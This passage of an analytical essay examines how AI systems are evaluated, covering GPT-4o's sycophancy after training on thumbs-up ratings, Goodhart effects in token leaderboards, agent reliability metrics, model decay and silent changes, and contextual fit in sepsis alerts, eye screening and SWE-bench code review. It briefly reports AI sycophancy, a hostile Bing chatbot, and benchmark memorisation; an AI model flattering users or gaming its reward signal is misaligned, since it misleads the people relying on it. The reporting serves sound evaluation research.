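The metrics that prevailed in this episode were also human ones. A thumbs-up measures user satisfaction, and the A/B test observed real people using the product. OpenAI could collect these measures quickly and add them up, as it could with accuracy. They were also poorly suited to catching this fault, because OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up rates, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn more of them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully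 accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results are good.

### Work with several tasks, only some of them measurable

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model what happens when people are rewarded only for the measurable part of their job. They start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Both could be right, because a reward affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

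Suppose the supplier of the hospital's letter-writing assistant has ten units of effort to divide between technical quality, *t*, and fit with the doctors who use it, *h*. The assistant's value to the hospital is

*V* = 2√*t* + 2√*h*

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either kind of work adds less value than the one before. An even split gives a value of 2√5 + 2√5, or about 8.94. If the hospital rewards only *t*, the supplier puts all ten units there and the value falls 29%, to 2√10, or about 6.32. But the hospital can see only the technical part of the value, which rises from 4.47 to 6.32, so it would observe a 41% improvement even though the product had become worse.

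Most of the loss comes from dropping *h* completely. Moving one unit back to *h* gives 2√9 + 2√1 = 8, which recovers nearly two-thirds of the loss. A different value formula would change these figures, but even a crude check on *h* is worth having wherever the first hours of neglected work are the most productive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how strong the reward for the measurable task should be. When the agent does some of both tasks and nobody can measure *h*, and if random error in measuring *t* is negligible, the best reward per unit of *t* is

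α = *B*ₜ − *B*ₕ × (*C*ₜₕ / *C*ₕₕ)

Here *B*ₜ and *B*ₕ are the values of a little more work on *t* and *h*. *C*ₜₕ is how much harder work on one task becomes when the agent does more of the other, and *C*ₕₕ is how quickly work on *h* gets harder as the agent does more of it. The second term is therefore the value lost when the reward draws effort away from *h*.

If both kinds of work use up the same hours, *C*ₜₕ equals *C*ₕₕ. At the even split in the hospital example, *B*ₜ also equals *B*ₕ, so the best reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a builder whose customer can measure punctuality but not care or courtesy. If a job done without care is worthless, a fixed fee is better than any bonus for finishing on time. The result depends on their assumption that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and, when no bonus favours one part of it, will divide it as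 the customer asks.

The formula can also support rewarding scores. If work on one task makes the other easier, *C*ₜₕ is negative and the reward for *t* should be higher than *B*ₜ. In AI, for example, a more capable model may follow a hospital's formatting rules without anyone having to rewrite the software. The case against rewarding benchmark scores therefore depends on whether technical work competes with work on fit or helps it, which could differ between products.

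The supplier in the example also has no reason to care about *h* except the hospital's reward. Real suppliers lose customers when doctors hate a product, although a long contract can delay that for years. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another solution, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could pay one team bonuses for benchmark scores and a second team a flat salary to work with the wards.

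### Measurement imbalance, Goodhart's law and the McNamara fallacy

Critics of AI metrics often merge three ideas that call for different remedies. One is measurement imbalance, where evaluators measure some things and leave out others. This can happen even when nobody is trying to raise a score, as when a student reports a model's accuracy and doesn't think to ask how people use it. The remedy is to measure more things.

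In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in a paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the popular version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Adding more metrics doesn't solve this problem, since people can game a new metric as readily as an old one.

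The McNamara fallacy is the error of treating whatever hasn't been measured as unimportant. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, when the military used counts of enemy dead as a sign of progress. A hospital can avoid this fallacy without measuring anything new by writing "we do not know whether doctors check the drafts" next to the accuracy score and giving that sentence some weight.

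The GPT-4o episode involved the first two and came close to the third. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it made thumbs-up ratings a target. It took its testers' unease seriously enough to discuss whether to stop the release, but it gave the numbers more weight.

In 2026 several technology companies provided a purer case of Goodhart's law by ranking employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and suppliers usually charge by the token. At Meta, an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics" that covered more than 85,000 staff and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that some people left agents running for hours to move up the ranking. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Munis estimates could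 have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

Amazon had a ranking called Kirorank and a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting, employees gave agents pointless tasks to raise their position, and Amazon dropped the ranking. The company said a group of employees had created it and it was never an official tool. But staff may not have felt free to ignore the ranking. One employee told 404 Media that they cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

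Before anyone published token counts, they may have been a fair sign of who was experimenting with AI. But tokens cost money, and a ranking that rewards using more of them will encourage waste. The companies did have a real problem in getting people to change how they work. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who criticises the rankings but thinks most people won't change without some incentive. Amazon now uses a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. That is closer to what Amazon wants, but it still doesn't measure whether the code was worth writing.

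### What numbers protect against

Without numbers, buyers would have to rely on testimonials. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, says that his best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive", but nobody outside Meta can check this. METR has found that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, and the Stanford physicians also overestimated their time savings. Critics who want evaluators to listen to users have to account for how often users misjudge themselves.

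Public tests also let outsiders catch errors, including errors in the tests themselves. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried GPT-4 on programming-contest problems in 2023, it regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggested that it had memorised the answers. They could check this because the problems were public and dated. Work on the agent leaderboard showed that an agent that does nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service test. A vague claim that an agent "handles airline customers well" would have been much harder to refute.

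This is a good argument for quantification, but not for technical metrics in particular. The Kyoto trial of document drafting measured time in minutes and compared randomly assigned groups, so it was as quantitative as a benchmark and could have embarrassed a supplier just as badly.

### Was capability the real bottleneck?

A less cynical possibility is that evaluators measured capability because a lack of it was holding AI systems back. Until recently, these systems failed at many of the tasks people wanted them to do, and there is little point in studying how nurses work with an agent that can't finish the job.

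To include this in the hospital example, suppose that fit with users adds no value until *t* reaches 10. The supplier should then put all ten units into technical quality, and a reward for *t* alone does no harm. If technical progress lowers the threshold to 8, the best split becomes 8 and 2, with a value of about 8.49, and the same reward now loses 25% of that value. A way of measuring that made sense in 2022 could therefore have become wasteful by 2026, even if no one acted foolishly.

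In two cases that fit this account, evaluators seem to have turned to other questions when capability stopped being the interesting one. After agents had nearly solved CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues tested how much an agent helps people. Hugging Face reports that the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused evaluations of new models to focus on reliability.

If need had guided evaluators, they should have tested the capabilities that users needed most. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that compared what clinicians said they wanted from AI with the available medical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and none covered the tasks they requested most urgently. A capability bottleneck also can't explain why leaderboards omit cost, or why exact matching dominates the scoring of language models when fuller ways of judging an answer exist.

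The GPT-4o case fits neither account well, and it suggests that a dimension sometimes goes unmeasured because nobody whose approval matters has asked for it. By April 2025 ChatGPT was capable enough to have 500 million weekly users, so a lack of capability was hardly preventing research on how it responded to them. Sycophancy was not especially hard to measure either, since OpenAI was adding tests for it to its release process within days of the rollback. The company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the decision to release a model.

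Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a history of the whole field. Early evaluators probably concentrated on technical metrics in large part because they needed to establish basic capability. Convenience and rewards better explain which technical metrics they chose and why they kept using them once systems became useful. A count of evaluations published in 2026 would test the two accounts more fairly than existing counts, which stop in 2025 or earlier.

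## Temporal stability: whether performance lasts

Developers usually publish a system's scores when they release it, but a hospital that buys a letter-writing assistant may use it for years. The assistant's results can differ from one day to another for four reasons, and each needs its own test.

The world may change while the model stays the same. If a new drug comes into use after the supplier trained the model, the assistant may describe it wrongly. Engineers call this ageing or model decay. The supplier may also alter the model, or the software around it, and go on selling it under the same name, which is a silent change. An assistant may start a long job well and get worse as it goes on, which is decay within a task. Finally, it may succeed at a job and then fail at the identical job a minute later, although nothing has changed. This is inconsistency. (Users change too, for instance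 by losing skills they no longer practise, but that is a matter of human factors.)

### Why inconsistency comes first

Inconsistency is different from change over time. Five copies of the assistant working side by side would disagree about as much as one copy working on five different days. A perfectly consistent assistant can also get worse, by giving the same advice after it has become outdated. Evaluators still need to measure consistency first, because until they know how much results vary by chance, they can't tell whether a lower score means that anything has changed.

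Suppose two agents both have 80% accuracy on a test of 25 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 20 tasks and fails the other five, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task. If A scores 18 on a later run, something has changed. But B will score between 18 and 22 on about four runs in five even if nothing has changed, so a fall from 22 to 18 could easily be luck.

A is also easier to work with. If it always fails on transplant patients, doctors can learn to write those letters themselves, whereas with B they have to check every letter equally carefully. B's one advantage is that it benefits from retrying. Given three attempts, it will succeed at least once on 99% of tasks, while A stays at 80%. But someone still has to pick out the good attempt, which is often easy for code, because a program can test it, and much harder for a discharge letter.

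Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put a number on this difference. They run each task several times and calculate

*C* = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A's consistency is therefore 1. B's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The chance that B succeeds eight times running on a given task is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

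The formula tends to give too high a score when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues use five, so the observed *p* will often be further from one half than the true chance of success. This adds 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5 to the expected score, where *p* is now the true chance. On average, B would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. Scores from five runs can still be compared with each other, but not with scores from 50.

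An earlier version of the formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* page sets out, had a more serious flaw. It gave a task 0 unless all the runs agreed, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Four readers spotted this independently, and scores rose after the team corrected it. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the draft, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The range is now 55% to 87%, though some of the rise comes from new models and other repairs to the test.

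### Testing 15 models for reliability

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability in the Princeton study. The team borrowed these dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task turn out alike? | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time and money |
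| Robustness | Does accuracy survive disruption? | Failing tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often, and how badly, does the agent break rules? | Compliance; severity of harm |

Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. The Brier score combines discrimination with calibration. The version used here is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1). Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

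Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web and work with files. From τ-bench, the customer-service test, the team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The agents did each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also tested them with reworded instructions, occasional deliberate tool failures, and renamed or reformatted data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

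Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Most models handled failing tools well, but many performed worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task and vary more in which they use.

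In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still listed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the finding may not hold for later models.

Most of these metrics do not measure temporal stability. The study compares different models rather than testing the same model at different dates, although the team recommends retesting at regular intervals. The robustness tests come closest to measuring stability. For example, renaming a database field lets testers simulate now how a later software update might affect a hospital's assistant, but these tests cover only the changes that testers have thought of.

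### How far to trust the reliability score

A review of the draft on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, strongly recommended the paper but questioned several choices. It criticised the equal weights, since a bank will care more about broken rules than about unpredictable running costs. It noted that a model's confidence in its own work can depend on the wording of the question, and that the ratings of how harmful each failure was come from a language model whose own reliability is uncertain. It also raised the possibility that the metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same property twice.

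A rough check of the figures on Princeton's tracker suggests that the overall score overlaps heavily with accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.88 across the 15 agents. Much of this correlation probably comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15. An agent that always reports complete confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so overconfident agents will gain on this metric by getting more tasks right.

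Consistency scores can also mislead buyers, because an agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-best outcome consistency, at 0.80. Buyers therefore need the accuracy figure to interpret the score.

It is hard to compare how fast reliability and accuracy are improving because they are on different scales. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, already lies between 0.84 and 0.99 and has little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge in their essay that reliability could be improving quickly in absolute terms, and that a linear trend would reach 100% within three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They also concede that very high accuracy could make the question moot, but say that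 unsupervised high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999%.

Even the most accurate agents still sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task under the same conditions. This direct observation is more certain than the comparison of trends. How much the inconsistency matters depends on who acts on the result. A doctor who reads every draft can catch a bad one, though this takes time. When an agent sends letters by itself, no one checks them first.

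### Models that age

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a paper about hospital radiology, distinguishes three changes in data that make a model worse. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the average patient gets older. In prior probability shift, the outcomes become more or less common, as a disease does during an epidemic. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, for example because the hospital revises which signs on a scan count as disease.

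Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured ageing in four standard types of forecasting model, all far simpler than today's language models. They used 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, waits for hospital examinations, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and repeated this 20,000 times with random dates. The measure was relative error:

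*E*(*d*) = error when the model is *d* days old ÷ error when it was new

The error is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The researchers chose data without abrupt changes and models that forecast well at first, conditions in which users would least expect decline. They found decline in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew, so a hospital watching only the average would have missed the problem. On one dataset, a neural network started to degrade after a year while a linear model stayed accurate, so watching for drift in the data is not enough to predict which model will fail.

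How serious a relative error of 2 is depends on how well the model initially fitted the data. If the overall variation in the data stays the same, a model that at first explains 90% of it will explain 80% after its error doubles, but one that starts at 70% will fall to 40%. The 91% figure also doesn't carry over to language models, because they work differently and suppliers often replace them before they have had much time to age, which causes other problems.

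### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test in the paper's first version, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that the model was getting worse, and the paper seemed to confirm this.

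But all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", and that in most cases neither had checked. They interpreted this as a change in the model's behaviour, not its capability. They made a similar criticism of the programming test, which counted code as a failure if the model had added any explanatory text around it.

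Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about what a model would score by calling every number composite. The March version did much better on this test than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, possibly because the composites were easier to identify. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so at least half were even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30.

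The prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, so the June version was not following the instruction. Without the instruction, its accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months.

The critics were right about the first version of the paper, but the distinction between behaviour and capability is little help to a customer. As Normal Tech points out, people build their work around prompts that suit a particular model, and those prompts can stop working when the model's behaviour changes. If a hospital's instructions no longer produce usable letters, the hospital can't use the assistant until somebody rewrites the instructions. OpenAI let customers stay on dated versions, but at that time it kept each one available for only a few months.

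### Quality drops that the supplier's tests missed

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions because OpenAI had labelled them, but quality can also fall when the supplier does not intend to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that worsened its Claude models' answers. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and, after a routine adjustment on 29 August, 16% in the worst hour.

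Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Such a fault is hard to find by testing. Suppose the wrong server cut the success rate from 80% to 60%. With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points. If the model were like agent B, a test would need more than 1,000 tasks both before and after the fault began for that drop to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real change from chance. With 0.8% of requests affected, it would need about half a million each time. Individual users could notice much sooner, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again and might get bad answers repeatedly.

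Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use, but in March and April 2026 it had quality problems again, this time with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March the company reduced how long the model reasons by default, because long waits had made the program seem frozen to some users. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. Anthropic's evaluations again did not reproduce the problem at first.

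The instruction about short messages had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3%, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company had known that reducing the model's reasoning would make it slightly worse but had judged the extra speed worth it. Users disagreed, so it reversed that change too. None of the three changes affected customers who connected their own software directly to the model. A hospital could therefore have used the same model throughout and seen its quality fall or hold steady, depending on which product it had bought.

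These accounts come from the supplier, which has an obvious interest in presenting the faults as honest mistakes. They are still good evidence that tests can miss a decline, because that is embarrassing for a supplier to admit.

### Decay within a long task

The Claude Code bug of 26 March also shows how an agent can get worse during a single job. To make resuming a session cheaper, Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

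An older case had no such simple cause. Rabanser and colleagues recall that when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, long conversations sometimes led it to express feelings for users or turn hostile. Microsoft responded by limiting their length.

A high failure rate on long tasks is not enough to show that performance decays. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a ten-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time, even though its success rate per step stays the same. If that rate drops to 97% halfway through the longer task, the agent will finish just 13% of the time. Scoring only the final result cannot distinguish accumulated errors from decay, so evaluators need to compare error rates early and late in a task. Checking each step helps against accumulated errors, while decay may require splitting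 the job into fresh sessions.

The Princeton study could not have observed much decay of this kind, since it stopped agents after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues list reliability over hours or days as a problem for future research. They suggest tracking how far an agent's working notes drift from reality, because a small error in the notes can misdirect every later step. Such drift hardly matters when an agent writes a single discharge letter, but it would matter if the agent handled a whole ward's paperwork in one session.

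### Why evaluators rarely test stability

Temporal stability looks easy to measure too, which is a problem for the part of premise 2 that blames convenience. The hospital could run the assistant on the same 50 old cases every Monday and plot the scores. The test would be automatic and inexpensive, and would produce a number as simple as accuracy. If convenience decided what evaluators measure, they should already be measuring stability.

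Rerunning a test can reveal inconsistency and large unannounced changes, but not ageing, because the test cases get old along with the model. An assistant with no information about this year's drugs will still score well on last year's patients. To detect ageing, the hospital needs recent cases and doctors to judge the new letters, which again takes up expert time. The Anthropic episodes also suggest that a small weekly test would miss a fault that badly affects a few users.

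One likely reason evaluators so rarely run even the cheap version is the wait. Collecting six months of results takes six months, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. A researcher would then be publishing findings about a product that nobody can buy any more. Developers need their figures on the day of release.

The other reason is probably that suppliers have little incentive to publish evidence of stability. A new record brings publicity, but a report that performance has not changed does not, and a public chart of weekly scores could only embarrass the supplier. Anthropic announced continuous checks after customers complained, which fits this explanation, although one company's history cannot prove it.

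Premise 2 therefore needs revising, because a metric can be easy to measure and still unpopular, as the neglect of cost on leaderboards already suggested. Evaluators favour metrics that are available by the time of release and that benefit whoever reports them. Temporal stability meets neither condition, even where the test itself costs almost nothing. A buyer can more easily give the supplier a reason to test for stability than shorten the wait for results. The hospital could require the supplier by contract to give notice before changing the model or the software around it, and to rerun an agreed set of recent cases each time.

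## Contextual fit: whether a system suits the place where it is used

Contextual fit is the match between a system and the place where people use it. An assistant can perform identically every day for years and still be useless to a particular hospital. Contextual fit is close to the more familiar ideas of generalisation, which means doing as well on new data as on the data used to build the system, and robustness, which means coping with disturbances.

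Suppose the letter-writing assistant generalises well, getting every discharge letter right even for patients unlike any in its training data, and is robust enough to cope when the network drops out or a doctor mistypes an instruction. But it lists a patient's drugs in a sentence, and the hospital's record system accepts only one drug per line, each with a code, so nobody can file the letters. Another hospital, whose system takes plain text, could use the same assistant as it is.

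A programmer might fix this in an afternoon, but could do so by changing either the assistant's output or the record system, which suggests that the fault is in the match between them. This differs from a lack of robustness. The Princeton reliability tests include reformatted data, but there the odd format is a departure from normal conditions, while this hospital uses it normally. Poor fit is harder to separate from a failure to generalise. If the letters are worse because the hospital's patients are much older than those in the training data, the assistant has failed to generalise and fits the hospital badly for that reason.

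Vishwarupe and colleagues write the dependence on setting as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *B* is the behaviour of the system in use, *M* is the model, *S* is the software and instructions around it, and *C* is the setting, including the users and whoever supervises them. They imagine two clinical systems that use the same model to answer a question about a drug interaction. One passes the question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of *M* alone cannot tell the two apart. The argument establishes that a model's score can't settle how a system will behave in a clinic, but not how large the difference usually is. That takes measurement, and medicine and software have some.

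### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' medical record software. Epic also supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

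A University of Michigan team tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. They measured its AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis, and most of those patients got antibiotics promptly anyway. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not got antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

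In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the model's poor accuracy on the data used to develop it. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Later work supports this explanation. When researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

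Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh does not call Epic's analysis wrong and attributes the disagreement to how each side defined the onset of sepsis. Using billing codes is a problem of contextual fit, since different hospitals can code the same illness differently. But dating sepsis from the doctor's response is a failure of construct validity, because it would make the alarm late everywhere, including at the hospitals that supplied the data.

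Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. Differences in study design may explain some of that variation.

They explain much less in Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), which applied one method to 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The study tested Epic's second version, which each site had tuned on its own past patients. This version beat the first at every site, but its performance still differed between sites.

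| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert setting of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. Wong and colleagues suggest that some of the variation comes from differences in patients, because sepsis that starts before someone reaches hospital seems easier to predict, and Emory and MetroHealth probably saw more of it. Laboratory routine may also contribute, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count and hospitals differ in how quickly they can run one.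 The study excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients because they met the definition within that hour and had no blood count.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process could take up to ten weeks. Google built a model that could find signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

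For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Google had designed the model to reject poor photographs to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Staff then had to tell those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections delayed the processing of the other images. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

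Equipment and routine caused this gap. The model still seems to have been able to recognise the disease in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the country's screening programme, found that it identified sight-threatening cases with 94.7% accuracy. The referral rule mattered as much as the lighting, because under the new system a slightly blurred photograph meant that the patient had to take a day off work. Beede and colleagues report that an eye doctor had previously looked at every photograph after the nurse, so a blurred one could presumably still get an expert opinion.

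A simple calculation shows how much an accuracy score can leave out:

share of patients with a correct result that day = share of photographs accepted × accuracy on those accepted

If a clinic takes one photograph of each patient, and the model accepts 80% of the photographs and gives a correct answer for 95% of those, then 76% of patients get a correct answer. Similarly, the sepsis alarm at Michigan detected 60% of the cases that the study counted, but only about 42% when patients without an early blood count are included.

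The Thai clinics are better evidence than the sepsis alarm for premise 3, the claim that value depends heavily on things like fit. Reading good photographs more accurately would not have helped the patients whose photographs the model rejected, but better predictions would have made the sepsis alarm more useful. The tool was still worth having where conditions suited it. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it. Google's team later worked with the clinics on new routines, such as training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

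### Code that passes the tests and code that a project accepts

Contextual fit can be measured most directly in software, because the maintainers who run an open-source project already decide whether each proposed change suits it. They merge the changes they approve into the project's code.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from 12 software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. The model writes a change, and two sets of automatic tests check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

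In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Nearly all of these changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

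Some of these rejections had little to do with fit, because the change did not solve the problem and the tests had missed an ordinary mistake. Other changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and another project might have accepted them. METR's results for successive Claude models suggest that the balance between these faults can shift. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many more changes passed the tests but few more were acceptable, because poor code quality replaced outright failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

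The comparison disadvantaged the models by giving them a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The comparison also favoured the models, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. In an earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), the reviewers did count missing tests, and none of the 15 changes was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, and METR estimated that these needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours over a typical task, so a change that fitted badly could still have saved time. Both projects were large and had strict rules on documentation and testing, so the same code might have been acceptable in a small company's internal tool.

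Automatic tests can also reject good code. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the progress of frontier models because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. METR found only one problem with such a test among the 27 it checked, but OpenAI concentrated on problems that models kept failing, where faulty tests are more likely.

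OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains how tests taken from real projects become too strict. Contributors and maintainers often discuss a change at length before merging it, and somebody then writes tests for that particular change. When the task is taken out of this context, a model can solve the problem in another reasonable way and still fail the tests because it wasn't given the discussion.

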